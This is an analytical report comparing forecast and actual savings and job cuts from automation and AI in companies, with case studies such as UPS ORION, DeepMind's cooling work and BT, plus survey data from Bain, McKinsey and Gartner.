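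O2 reported a much smaller cash benefit than its claims about labour would suggest. SSON says O2 had an offshore back office of 400 FTE and used RPA to cut manual labour and operating costs by over 30%. At HfS Research's price of $30,000 per offshore worker, 30% of 400 FTE would be worth $3.6 million a year. O2's reported net benefit averaged about £317,000 a year. The 30% may include savings from other changes, or O2 may have used much of the freed time to handle more work.

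Freed hours are easiest to turn into cash savings when a whole team does one task. At the energy company, 25 to 30 people corrected doubtful meter readings, and the business case called for about 60% fewer of them, or 15 to 18 FTE. Managers could remove that many posts and leave the rest of the team to handle the exceptions. Lacity and colleagues call the project highly successful but don't report how many posts were removed. If a robot instead saves 24 minutes a day for each of 100 clerks in different offices, the total is also 5 FTE on an eight-hour day, but managers would have to reorganise the remaining work before they could remove anyone.

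Savings may be even easier to achieve on work done by a supplier. The energy company used robots to take back 5% to 10% of its back-office work from India. If the supplier charged for each transaction, the company's bill would fall as soon as the robots took over, without any redundancies. A fixed price or a minimum volume would delay the saving until the company could renegotiate the contract.

According to Deloitte's 2017 survey, companies typically reduced the cost of their own employees by not replacing people who left, freezing recruitment, or moving people into "higher value roles". The first two lower spending only as fast as people leave, and the third usually frees capacity without lowering spending. The drug maker AstraZeneca, for example, used RPA to take on more work without raising its costs. That is a benefit, but it would not have met a forecast of a smaller payroll.

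Many companies stopped promising cost savings. Deloitte's *Robotic roll-outs reap results* (2018) reported that only 5% of businesses implementing RPA were doing so just to cut costs, down from 21% a year earlier. Deloitte saw the drop as a sign of maturity. Some companies had good reasons to pursue other goals, such as a Japanese telecoms firm that needed robots because its workforce was shrinking. But it is also easier to meet a productivity target than to reduce spending.

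Even the forecasts of freed capacity may have been too high. In Deloitte's 2019 survey of 523 organisations, executives expected automation to increase their workforce capacity by 27% over three years, equivalent to 2.4 million full-time employees. In 2020, companies past the pilot stage reported an increase of 12% since they had started automating. They still had two years to reach 27%, but the 12% included any gains made before the 2019 forecast. Many companies in Bain's 2026 survey plan to pay for AI with savings from earlier automation, but they can spend only the part of this capacity that they turned into cash.

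## Machine learning in companies before generative AI, 2015 to 2022

An RPA robot follows rules people have written. Machine learning software works out its own rules from past examples and uses them to make predictions, such as which clause in a contract sets the interest rate, or how much electricity a cooling system will use over the next hour. It can handle work that is too varied for fixed rules, but some of its predictions will be wrong. The savings depend on how often it is wrong, how much each mistake costs, and whether anyone acts on the predictions.

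Suppose an insurer pays clerks $20 for each of the 100,000 claims they assess a year, and each wrong decision costs $300. The clerks get 1% of claims wrong. In the last row of the table, the software passes clerks the 30% of claims with the lowest confidence scores. That 30% contains three-quarters of the mistakes the software would have made on its own, and the clerks get 1% of those claims wrong too.

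| Who assesses the claims | Clerks' pay | Cost of mistakes | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | $2.0m | $0.3m | – |
| Software that gets 4% wrong | $0 | $1.2m | $1.1m |
| Software that gets 8% wrong | $0 | $2.4m | −$0.1m |
| Software that gets 4% wrong, with clerks taking the hardest 30% | $0.6m | $0.39m | $1.31m |

A business case that counted only the clerks' pay would forecast a saving of $2 million from replacing them all. The insurer would actually save about half of that, or lose money if the software made twice as many mistakes. It saves the most by keeping some of the clerks, so the most profitable system isn't the one that removes the most jobs. (The table leaves out the cost of the software.)

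### Reading claims and contracts

In early 2017 the Japanese insurer Fukoku Mutual Life became a well-known example of AI replacing office workers. It planned to use IBM's Watson Explorer to read the hospital records and other documents used to determine payouts. The World Economic Forum's *Worried about AI taking your job?* (2017) reported that the software would gather the information and the remaining staff would process the final payout.

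Fukoku's forecast was unusually complete. Life Insurance International reported an installation cost of 200 million yen (about $1.7 million), maintenance of about 15 million yen a year, and savings of about 140 million yen a year from cutting 34 staff. After maintenance, the company would save about 125 million yen a year and recover the installation cost in about 1.6 years. Fortune (2017) reported that the company aimed to recover the cost within two years and hoped for a 30% rise in productivity.

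The staffing figures are roughly consistent with that hope. Finextra's *Japanese insurer to replace 30% of workers with AI* reported that 131 employees had previously read the documents. If they became 30% more productive, about 101 could do the same work, which would free 30 people. Fukoku could still have met its two-year payback target with a realisation ratio as low as 0.82, but at 0.5 payback would have taken 3.6 years.

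Fukoku does not appear to have published the results. That shouldn't count as a failure, because an insurer has little reason to announce that an internal system is working as planned.

Even a later headcount figure would have been hard to interpret. Fukoku planned to make most of the 34 job cuts among 47 workers on contracts of about five years, which it could let expire whether or not the software worked. It had also begun cutting staff before it installed the system. A better test would be the number of claims handled per remaining employee and the number of wrong payouts. Another insurer, Dai-ichi Life, was already using Watson to assess payments alongside human checks, apparently without major staff cuts.

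JPMorgan Chase's contract-reading software, COiN, became even better known, although the bank published less about its savings. In *Redefining the Financial Services Industry*, a 2017 letter, the bank's chief operating officer wrote that COiN could extract 150 pieces of information from 12,000 commercial credit agreements in seconds, and that manual review would take "as many as 360,000 hours per year". The headline of an ABA Journal article, *JPMorgan Chase uses tech to save 360,000 hours of annual work*, presented that upper limit as the amount saved.

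The 360,000 hours work out to 30 hours per agreement, or 12 minutes for each of the 150 items. A lawyer might well need that long for a complete review, but the letter does not say that lawyers had been doing complete reviews. If they had normally looked up only 30 items, at 12 minutes each, COiN would have replaced 72,000 hours of work. At 1,800 hours a year per employee, that is 40 full-time equivalents instead of 200. If a lawyer then spent an hour checking each agreement, the checks would take 12,000 hours, which is 3% of 360,000 hours but 17% of 72,000.

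The letter gives no dollar saving for COiN and no earlier forecast, but it forecasts run-rate savings of more than $30 million from RPA in 2017. Part of COiN's value may also have come from avoiding mistakes, because the bank attributed about 80% of its loan-servicing errors to misinterpreted contracts.

### Cooling data centres and other buildings

Energy savings are easier to check than freed hours because meters record energy use. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, described a test at one of Google's working data centres. DeepMind, an AI company that Google owns, had trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict how different settings would affect energy use. Following the software's recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40%.

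The test also reduced "PUE overhead" by 15%. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use, and the overhead is the part above 1. In a data centre with a PUE of 1.12, cutting the overhead of 0.12 by 15% lowers the PUE to about 1.10 and saves 1.6% of the building's electricity.

Some later accounts overstated this result. Current News reported that DeepMind had cut electricity use at Google's data centres by 15%, about nine times the saving in this example. Data Centre Magazine (2026) said the 40% applied across Google's global fleet and the 15% was an improvement in PUE itself. A 15% fall from 1.12 would give a PUE of 0.95, which is impossible because a building can't use less energy than the computers inside it.

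Google's operators used the recommendations for a time, but told DeepMind that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. DeepMind then gave the software direct control of the cooling. According to DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, the software was saving around 30% on average after a few months and was running in multiple data centres. If Google had used the 40% from the test as its forecast, the realisation ratio would be 0.75. DeepMind had limited the software to a narrower range of settings for safety, and expected savings to grow as it relaxed those limits.

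The best measurements come from *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), which describes tests of a similar system at two commercial sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The researchers worked with Trane, a company that supplies building controls. For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's ordinary controls ran the cooling plant on alternate days. The researchers compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. Under the AI, the plant used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

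A building owner who expected 40% after reading about Google would therefore have had a realisation ratio of 0.23 to 0.33. Commercial buildings are harder to control than data centres because demand changes with the number of people inside. Trane had also improved its ordinary controls before the test, so the AI might save more at an average building. But it saved less in hot weather and when demand was high, which is when cooling uses the most energy, so savings over a full year could be smaller.

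Luo and colleagues do not give the project's cost, but their description suggests that it took a lot of skilled work. The team had to specify 59 limits on the controls and 24 on conditions such as water temperature. Early models could predict energy use fairly well without using the control settings. Trane's controls had rarely varied many of those settings, so the models had learned to rely on other data, such as the weather, and could not help choose a cheaper setting. To learn more, the AI had to try new settings on the real plant, which produced only about 300 readings a day.

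The savings from a smaller building might not cover the cost of this work. More than three years later, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still described the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

In 2017 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, seemed to suggest that optimisation could save 10% of a country's energy use, according to DV Hardware's summary of a Financial Times interview. National Grid, which ran Britain's electricity transmission network, confirmed that it was exploring a "possible partnership" with DeepMind. Neither company appears to have published any resulting savings.

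The 10% was an estimate of what might be possible, like Blinder's count of jobs that could move abroad, so the lack of a result doesn't make it a failed forecast. The cooling test was also weak support for the estimate, because Google can adjust its own pumps and chillers, while a grid operator has little control over the factories and homes that use its electricity.

### UPS's delivery routes

The delivery company UPS published both forecasts and results for ORION, software that plans the order of each driver's deliveries. ORION mainly uses optimisation, not machine learning. It takes the day's addresses and searches for a cheaper order in which to visit them. As with a prediction, though, a better route produces savings only if the driver can follow it.

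The first version failed that test. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017), written by UPS employees, explains that this version's routes varied too much from day to day and ignored how staff had loaded the van. It also scheduled some business deliveries near the end of the day and used inaccurate maps. UPS gave the team 12 months to prove the idea or shut the project down.

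The second version stayed closer to drivers' usual routes. The team tried it at one centre with about 20 drivers in 2008, and then at ten more centres. The project was still hard to justify because correcting the maps, preparing other data and training people took an estimated 17 working days per route. The team eventually reduced this to six. With 700 people working 250 days a year, deployment to 55,000 routes would take 1.9 years instead of 5.3.

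Supply & Demand Chain Executive (2013) covered the launch of the national rollout. UPS (2015) and UPS (2016) later forecast the total saving. The result comes from *The four C's of winning with IoT* (2018), in which INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, summarized a Forbes article.

| Date | Drivers using ORION that year | Stated annual saving |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 7,150 | up to $50m for each mile cut from every driver's day |
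| March 2015 | 38,456 | more than $300m expected at full rollout |
| April 2016 | 55,000 planned | $300m to $400m expected at full rollout |
| June 2018 | US rollout complete | $350m to $400m reported |

Dividing the midpoint of the 2018 result by the midpoint of the 2016 forecast gives a realisation ratio of 1.07. UPS had raised its forecast twice during the rollout, so the ratio against its original forecast would probably be higher. But by 2016 the company had several years of results from thousands of drivers, which made forecasting much easier than it is for a company writing its first business case. Costs were somewhat less predictable. INFORMS had put them at $250 million at full deployment, while Holland and colleagues put them at $295 million, 18% more.

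The 2018 figure may not be a new measurement. FreightWaves' *FreightTech 25* reported that ORION cut 6 to 8 miles from a typical daily route and that each mile was worth $50 million a year. Multiplying those numbers gives $300 million to $400 million, the same range as the forecast. The $50 million figure dates from the 2013 launch.

A finance group with no stake in the project verified that ORION had saved $320 million by December 2015, which allows a better check of the forecast. If every driver who used ORION in a given year used it for the whole year, the savings covered about 68,000 driver-years, or about $4,700 per driver-year. If the number of drivers instead rose steadily during each year, they covered about 49,000 driver-years, or about $6,600 per driver-year. At those rates, all 55,000 drivers would save $260 million to $360 million a year. The forecast of $300 million to $400 million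 was therefore plausible, though perhaps slightly high.

Little of this money comes from fuel. UPS expected to save 10 million gallons a year, which would be worth $25 million at $2.50 a gallon. Most of the rest must be drivers' time. UPS estimated that one wasted minute per driver per day cost it $15 million a year, so saving a further $325 million would require saving about 22 minutes per driver per day.

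If drivers used the freed time to deliver more parcels, part of the saving would come from avoided hiring rather than lower spending. UPS's 2016 announcement combined the two as "savings and cost avoidance". Even at $350 million, the total was about 0.6% of the company's 2015 revenue of $58 billion.

The way UPS introduced ORION probably made its forecasts more accurate. Each centre had to show a set level of improvement for at least two weeks before the deployment team moved on, so managers could base the national forecast on measured results. Drivers also kept some discretion. In Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, Jack Levis, who led the project, said drivers "can do some things that ORION can't do". But ORION may not be typical, since it won a major award in its field, and projects that UPS or its competitors abandoned would have received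 far less attention.

### What the surveys measured

Surveys from these years covered many more companies and found mostly modest results. MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG surveyed more than 2,500 executives for *Winning With AI* (2019), and seven in ten companies reported little or no impact from AI so far. Their 2020 survey of more than 3,000 managers found that only about one company in ten was getting significant financial benefits from AI.

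McKinsey's surveys look more favourable, partly because McKinsey asked a different question. In 2019, 44% of respondents at companies using AI said it had reduced costs in the business units that used it. A company where AI lowered one department's costs by 2% could count towards McKinsey's 44% but not towards MIT and BCG's one in ten. McKinsey grouped the reductions into bands by size, as Bain did in its 2026 survey.

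McKinsey also asked about company-wide profits. In 2021, 27% of respondents at companies using AI attributed at least 5% of earnings before interest and taxes to it, up from 22% in 2020. Those earnings reflect higher sales as well as lower costs, and few companies could have measured AI's share precisely. Both BCG and McKinsey sell advice on AI, so they benefit from results that make AI look valuable but hard to use well.

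These results show how many companies were benefiting from AI, but they do not compare each company's gains with its forecast. A company that accurately forecast savings of $1 million might report no significant benefit, while one that expected $500 million and saved $100 million could report a significant benefit despite a realisation ratio of 0.2. Many companies had also only recently started using AI, so "no impact so far" could mean that a project was unfinished. The surveys are reasonable evidence that large gains were uncommon. To measure forecast error, the researchers would have needed to ask what each company had forecast in its business case.

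## Generative AI and agents: what executives expected and what they reported

Generative AI produces text, images or computer code in response to a request in ordinary language. An AI agent uses the same kind of model to carry out a task with several steps, such as reading a customer's complaint, looking up the order and issuing a refund. Unlike an RPA robot, neither needs a programmer to write a rule for every case, so companies can try them on far more kinds of office work.

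Researchers have also kept better records of what companies expected this time. In several surveys, executives have forecast AI's effects on their own companies, and two of the surveys, by Bain and McKinsey, include results to compare with the forecasts.

### Bain's targets and results

Bain & Company's 2026 survey of 951 companies is the only one that compares cost-savings targets with actual results. The percentages below cover companies that measured their savings.

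| Cost saving | Companies that targeted it | Companies that achieved it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 25% | 40% |
| 11% to 20% | 37% | 29% |
| 21% to 30% | 17% | 10% |
| Everyone else | 21% | 21% |

The Decoder's *Bain study finds companies miss AI savings targets* reported that 14% of companies saved more than 21%. Since 10% saved between 21% and 30%, about 4% must have saved more than 30%. That leaves 17% with no stated result, which may have saved nothing, seen costs rise or not known how much they saved. The 21% with no stated target could include companies that aimed for more than 30% and others that had no target.

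These bands allow a rough estimate of the averages. The first row of the next table leaves out "everyone else" and uses each band's midpoint (5%, 15.5% or 25.5%) as the average for its companies. The other rows change those assumptions, using 35% as the average for companies above 30%.

| Assumption | Average target | Average saving | Realisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoints, leaving out "everyone else" | 14.3% | 11.4% | 0.80 |
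| The same, but companies in the lowest band targeted 8% on average and saved 3% | 15.3% | 10.4% | 0.68 |
| Midpoints, counting the 4% that saved more than 30% but nobody else from the last row | 14.3% | 12.6% | 0.88 |
| Midpoints, if the 21% all targeted more than 30% and the 17% saved nothing | 18.7% | 10.4% | 0.56 |
| The second and fourth rows combined | 19.4% | 9.6% | 0.50 |

The ratio could therefore be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. Few companies would approve a project to save only 1% or 2%, but many could end up saving that little. Some companies presumably aimed for more than 30%. Both points suggest a ratio below 0.80, perhaps around 0.7.

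The average also doesn't show how many companies missed their targets. Bain says a "meaningful group" achieved the savings they targeted, but doesn't give its size. At least 54% of companies targeted savings of more than 10%, and 43% saved that much. If the same companies answered both questions, at least 11% aimed for more than 10% and failed to reach it. The true share that missed is probably much higher, because the 11% excludes companies that saved more than 10% but less than they targeted.

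The ratio for all 951 companies, including those that didn't measure their savings, is probably lower. The survey's full name, the Automation and AI Pathfinder Survey, suggests that some of the savings came from RPA and other older tools.

Bain's article doesn't explain whether the savings are a share of a company's total costs or only of the costs in the departments that used the technology. The second seems more likely. A company with revenue of $100 million and costs of $90 million would more than double its profit, from $10 million to $23.5 million, by cutting its total costs by 15%. If 29% of companies had made savings on that scale, it would be obvious in their accounts.

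Bain also advises finance chiefs on what to do "if the previous program delivered 60% of its targeted savings". The 60% is hypothetical, not the survey's realisation ratio. The advice matters most to the 44% of companies that planned to pay for new AI with savings from earlier automation. At a ratio of 0.7, a company that had counted on $10 million would have $7 million to spend.

### Agents that still need people

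Only 7% of the companies in Bain's survey ran fully autonomous agents in production. The most common arrangement, at 38%, required a person to approve the agent's decisions. Another 32% let agents work within set limits and had people handle the exceptions.

To illustrate the effect on a savings forecast, suppose a clerk takes 10 minutes to handle a request and the business case assumes that an agent will handle every request alone.

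| How the agent works | Clerk's time per request | Labour saved | Ratio to the business case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 0 minutes | 100% | 1.0 |
| Passes a quarter of requests to the clerk | 2.5 minutes on average | 75% | 0.75 |
| Clerk spends 4 minutes checking each request | 4 minutes | 60% | 0.6 |

The agent could work as its developers intended in all three rows, but the forecast fails in the last two because it left out the clerk's work. Experts also still had work to do with Amazon's tool for tracking tax rules, one of Bain's success stories. They accepted 80% of its summaries unchanged, but they had to read all of them and correct or reject the other 20%.

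Among companies that achieved their savings targets, 50% let agents work within set limits or more freely, compared with 38% of those that fell short. More autonomy may have produced larger savings, but companies would also have been more willing to give autonomy to agents that made fewer mistakes.

De Lima, Johnston and Malin analysed two sets of surveys for the data company S&P Global and reported that only 22% of AI projects aimed for full autonomy. A forecast that assumed removing people entirely would therefore be wrong for most projects.

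### Job cuts a year later

Two McKinsey surveys allow a before-and-after comparison of forecasts about jobs. The first ran in June and July 2025 and had 1,993 participants, according to *AI at work but not at scale*. The second ran in May and June 2026 and had 1,719. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of participants whose organisations used AI.

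| Effect of AI on total headcount over a year | Expected in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of more than 20% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Fall of 11% to 20% | 8% | 4% | 10% |
| Fall of 3% to 10% | 20% | 8% | 26% |
| Any of these falls | 32% | 14% | 39% |
| Little or no change | 43% | 66% | 43% |
| Increase of 3% or more | 13% | 8% | 10% |
| Don't know | 12% | 13% | 8% |

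(Some figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Although 32% of respondents had expected a cut, fewer than half as many reported one. Even if AI had led to cuts at every organisation that answered "don't know", the total would be 27%, so those answers can't explain the whole gap.

The cuts that did happen were not unusually large. If we use the midpoint of each band, and 25% for cuts of more than 20%, the cuts expected in 2025 averaged 3.5% of headcount across all respondents, while the reported cuts averaged 1.6%. The ratio is 0.46, close to the 0.44 from dividing 14% by 32%. This calculation weights every respondent equally, so it doesn't measure the total number of jobs.

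A cut had to be at least 3% to count. A company with 10,000 employees that used AI to eliminate 250 jobs would fall under "little or no change", even though it might save $20 million a year. But the same threshold applied in both years, so it doesn't explain why the results were lower than the forecasts.

Most respondents answered only one of the two surveys. Tinkoff and colleagues also looked separately at the 552 people who answered both and found the same pattern, so the change in sample probably didn't cause the gap. But they don't give the figures for this group or report how many of those who forecast a cut later reported one. Some of the 14% may have been companies that had expected no change.

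The second survey also began about ten months after the first, so it missed any cuts that companies made at the end of the forecast year. Such cuts would have to be very common to explain the 18-point gap. Other companies may have expected cuts too soon. The share of large organisations scaling up their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% between the surveys, and cuts could follow once those agents are working. The share of respondents forecasting a cut also rose, from 32% to 39%.

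A company can miss its forecast of job cuts and still meet its forecast of savings. In the 2026 survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. That avoids the purchase cost without removing any jobs, although someone then has to maintain the software.

Depending on the department, 25% to 41% of respondents also reported lower costs, with the highest share in supply chain management. Most of these reductions were 10% or less, and no more than 7% of respondents reported a reduction of 20% or more in any department. Across the whole organisation, 37% attributed at least some increase in operating profit to AI, about the same as in 2025. That includes profit from higher sales, so fewer than 37% may have had a net cost saving.

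### Forecasts for the next three years

McKinsey's respondents were not a random sample, and 36% of them worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) used surveys that better represent ordinary firms. With help from central banks, they questioned executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026.

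About 69% of the firms used AI, but more than 90% of executives reported that it had no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee. The average reported effect was a 0.29% increase in productivity and almost no change in employment.

The same executives expected much larger effects over the next three years. The researchers also put the questions to about 3,000 US employees.

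| Who made the forecast | Productivity over three years | Employment over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Executives in all four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| US executives | +2.3% | −1.2% |
| UK executives | +1.9% | −1.4% |
| US employees | +0.9% | +0.5% |

A fall of 0.7% would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028 across the four countries. The estimate excludes jobs at companies that don't exist yet, so it isn't a forecast of total employment.

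Executives decide how many people to hire, so they should know more than their employees about planned cuts. Employees may also overlook cuts made by hiring fewer people, because they are less likely to notice a job that their company never advertised. UK executives who expected AI to reduce employment thought that about two-thirds of the reduction would come this way. But the McKinsey results show that people can also expect more cuts than their organisations make.

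The average forecast, a fall of 0.7%, depends heavily on a few firms. Executives chose from ranges, and the researchers counted any fall of more than 5% as 7.5%. Only 8% of firms expected a fall of more than 5%, but if those firms expected to cut 15% on average, the overall forecast would be a fall of 1.3%, almost twice as large.

UK executives raised their forecast of how much AI would reduce employment over three years from 0.8% in early 2025 to 1.4% by the end of the year. AI use had spread from 61% of UK firms to 71% in the meantime, so they had some reason to expect more. But they reported that AI had reduced employment by only 0.14% over the previous three years. Nobody can fully check the new forecasts until about the end of 2028.

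Yotzov and colleagues argue that the forecasts deserve some trust because executives in the US and UK surveys have a good record of predicting their own companies' growth, but the evidence for this is mixed. In a chart of more than 40,000 employment forecasts, firms that forecast faster growth did tend to grow faster, but the differences between firms were smaller than forecast. The slope is 0.47, so if one firm forecast growth 10 percentage points higher than another's, its actual growth was only about 4.7 points higher on average.

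A slope below 1 doesn't mean that the average forecast was too high, because forecasts that were too high at some firms and too low at others could cancel out. Executives also have much more experience predicting next year's sales than predicting what a new technology will do in three years.

### Productivity that hasn't reached revenue

Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta run a regular survey of chief financial officers (CFOs). For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues used that survey and some additional ones to question nearly 750 financial executives between November 2025 and January 2026. They measured productivity in two ways.

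First, they asked how much AI had changed output per worker. Then they asked separately how much it had changed revenue and the number of employees, and subtracted the percentage change in employees from the percentage change in revenue. If AI raised a company's revenue by 1% and reduced its workforce by 0.5%, the implied productivity gain would be about 1.5%.

| Average productivity gain from AI | Reported directly | Implied by revenue and employment |
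|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 2026 (expected) | 3.0% | 1.8% |

For 2025, the implied gain was a third of the reported one. At a company with revenue of $100 million and 500 employees, the reported gain of 1.8% would raise revenue per employee from $200,000 to $203,600, while the implied gain of 0.6% would raise it to $201,200.

Baslandze and colleagues think the main reasons are that revenue takes time to rise after work improves, and that some improvements in quality haven't affected revenue yet. They point out that the gain executives reported for 2025 matches the implied gain for 2026, which would fit a one-year delay in revenue. But the 2026 figure is a forecast, so it can't confirm the delay, though the actual results for that year could.

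Executives may also have overestimated the gain, or employees may have spent the time AI saved on work that customers don't pay for. McKinsey found a similar contrast in 2026, when 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity but 37% attributed any operating profit to it. The implied measure can also understate productivity gains. If a company uses AI to produce more but lowers its prices, its revenue per worker can stay the same even though its output per worker has risen.

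These CFOs did not forecast large savings. On a scale of 0 to 4, they rated production efficiency 2.9 on average as a reason for investing in AI, compared with 2.0 for reducing labour costs and 1.8 for reducing other costs. Companies with at least 500 employees reported almost no change in non-labour operating costs in 2025 and expected AI to lower them by about 0.3% in 2026. Richmond Fed (2025) also reported that CFOs did not expect AI to produce measurable cost savings in 2026.

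That is far from Bain's targets of 11% to 20%. The CFOs were describing their whole companies, many of which had barely started using AI. The median company in the sample had 118 employees, and the median planned spending on AI for 2026 was $35,000, or roughly $300 per employee. An executive running an AI programme in one department of a large company could reasonably expect a much bigger percentage saving there.

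The executives' job forecasts were also modest. Large companies expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7% in 2026, though the researchers' summary, *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), gives 0.8%. Smaller companies expected a slight increase. For the whole economy, the researchers estimated a fall of less than 0.4%.

Angelo (2026), in *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year*, converted this into about 502,000 jobs and compared it with the roughly 55,000 layoffs in 2025 for which employers named AI as a reason. The comparison doesn't show that layoffs will rise ninefold, because the 502,000 figure is an estimated net change in employment, which also includes posts that companies leave empty.

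### Other results from 2026

In the S&P Global analysis, De Lima and colleagues found that the share of businesses where AI had reduced employment over the past 12 months was 5 percentage points larger than the share where it had increased employment. The previous edition had described AI's effect as neutral to slightly positive. The change could mean that cuts exceeded what companies had expected, but De Lima and colleagues don't compare the result with an earlier forecast.

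The businesses expected a smaller net effect of −2 points over the next year, while McKinsey's respondents expected more cuts. Company size may explain some of the difference. Large companies in the S&P Global analysis forecast a net effect of −13 points, and small ones forecast +3. A company that removes one job counts the same in these balances as one that removes a thousand, so the balances can't be converted into a number of jobs or a saving.

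De Lima and colleagues also reported that respondents considered 46% of the AI projects launched in the past year to be on track for a positive return within 12 months, but only 37% were already in use and delivering value. "On track" is another forecast, and some of those projects will presumably take longer.

The research firm Gartner published a much bleaker figure in October 2026. *Three actions HR must take to realise growth from AI* (Gibson, 2026) reported that 97% of organisations could not achieve their desired cost savings through productivity alone, although three-quarters of board members expected AI to deliver productivity and cost savings. *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’* (Kelly, 2026) gave the same result as 3% of organisations achieving their "desired cost savings" through productivity gains, but its headline described this 3% as the only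 companies to have recorded any savings.

A company that wanted to save 20% and saved 15% would be among the 97%, with a realisation ratio of 0.75. A company that reached its target partly by renegotiating contracts might be among them too. Bain found that 43% of companies that measured their savings had saved more than 10%, so it is very unlikely that only 3% of companies have saved anything.

Gibson also reported that 38% of companies were over budget on AI, which reduces their net savings. In another survey, Gartner found that about 11% of organisations did not know what their function had spent on AI in 2025, so they couldn't calculate a net saving. Gartner (2026) reported in October that 44% of chief executives struggled to demonstrate financial returns from AI to stakeholders, though some may have had returns they couldn't measure.

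The most positive news of the autumn came from Deloitte. In November, Hale (2026) reported in *'The progress is real'* that some firms were finally seeing a return on their AI investment but still didn't know what worked. As with ERP, a company can get a positive return and still save much less than it forecast. Neither this result nor Gartner's shows that companies typically meet or beat their savings targets.

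Even large job cuts may not mean that AI is saving money. Gartner's *Autonomous Business and AI Layoffs May Create Budget Room* (2026) described a survey of 350 respondents in which about 80% of the organisations testing or using autonomous technology had reduced their workforce. That is far above McKinsey's 14%, probably because Gartner selected companies that were further ahead with automation and may have counted smaller cuts or cuts made for other reasons. Organisations with high returns cut staff at nearly the same rate as those with modest or negative returns. If the cuts had mostly come from software taking over the work, the companies with the best returns should have cut more.

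## Companies that announced AI-driven job cuts or savings

When a company credits AI with job cuts or savings, press reports often fail to distinguish between whether jobs were cut, whether costs fell, and whether AI did the work. A company can cut jobs and spend the money elsewhere. It can lower its costs without AI because it had too many staff or less work to do. AI can also take over work at a company that keeps all its staff.

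The six companies in the table all made well-known public claims with a number attached.

| Company | Date | Claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | May 2023 | AI and automation could replace 30% of 26,000 back-office roles, or 7,800 | 2028 |
| BT | May 2023 | Up to 55,000 fewer staff and contractors | 2030 |
| Klarna | February 2024 | AI assistant doing the work of 700 agents and adding $40m to profit | end of 2024 |
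| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | July 2025 | 45 call-centre jobs no longer needed | immediate |
| Salesforce | September 2025 | Support staff already cut from 9,000 to about 5,000 | – |
| Block | February 2026 | Over 40% of staff to go | mid-2026 |

Averaging these companies' results would be misleading, because claims become famous when they are unusually large or go wrong. Some of the companies also forecast job cuts without saying how much money they would save.

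### BT's savings are ahead of schedule

BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, has the best record of the six. According to Total Telecom, it aimed to cut £3 billion of costs by 2025 and did so a year early, which is a realisation ratio of at least 1.0. In May 2024 it set a goal of cutting another £3 billion from its annual costs by March 2029, at a one-off cost of £1 billion. TelecomTV's *BT plans further cuts as sales growth proves elusive* reported that BT had cut £1.5 billion after two years, 25% more than the £1.2 billion that an even pace would have produced.

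The savings have cost more than planned, though. BT had spent £800 million, 80% of its original budget, to achieve half of the planned savings. In May 2026 it raised the target to £3.7 billion and the budget to £1.4 billion, and extended the deadline by a year, according to Newswav. New annual savings had also fallen, from about £920 million in the first year to £580 million in the second. Even so, paying £800 million once to save £1.5 billion a year is a very good return.

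BT's profits have risen far less than these savings suggest. BT (2025) describes them as "gross annualised cost savings", so they are annual rates that don't subtract the cost of achieving them. Between October 2025 and March 2026 BT added about £330 million of annual savings, which should have saved about £165 million over the next six months. But Telecompaper's *BT Group revenue up 1 percent to GBP 8.8 billion* reported that adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation rose by only 1% in those six months, or about £40 million, because income from voice services was falling. Revenue also rose by about 1%, so BT's operating costs stayed roughly the same instead of falling by the announced amount. They would presumably have risen without the savings.

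BT's job cuts are roughly on schedule. It had 130,000 staff and contractors in May 2023 and 108,000 in March 2026, so it had made 40% of the maximum planned cut in about three of the seven years. Williams (2026), in *BT sheds nearly another 8,000 jobs as cost-cutting helps boost earnings*, reported a further fall by the end of September. EconoTimes' *BT’s Half-Year Pretax Profit Climbs 12% to £1.1 Billion* (2026) put the new total at 90,000.

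The 90,000 excludes BT's international business, so it doesn't show that 40,000 jobs have gone or that BT has reached its original target range of 75,000 to 90,000 several years early. Excluding that business, BT had about 97,700 people in March, which implies that the international business employed about 10,000. If it still does, the comparable total is about 100,000, and about 30,000 jobs have gone, or 54% of the maximum. BT's *Half-year Financial Report* now treats the international business as discontinued, ahead of a joint venture with the American company Verizon. If those 10,000 people move to the venture, BT's headcount will fall without software taking over any of their work.

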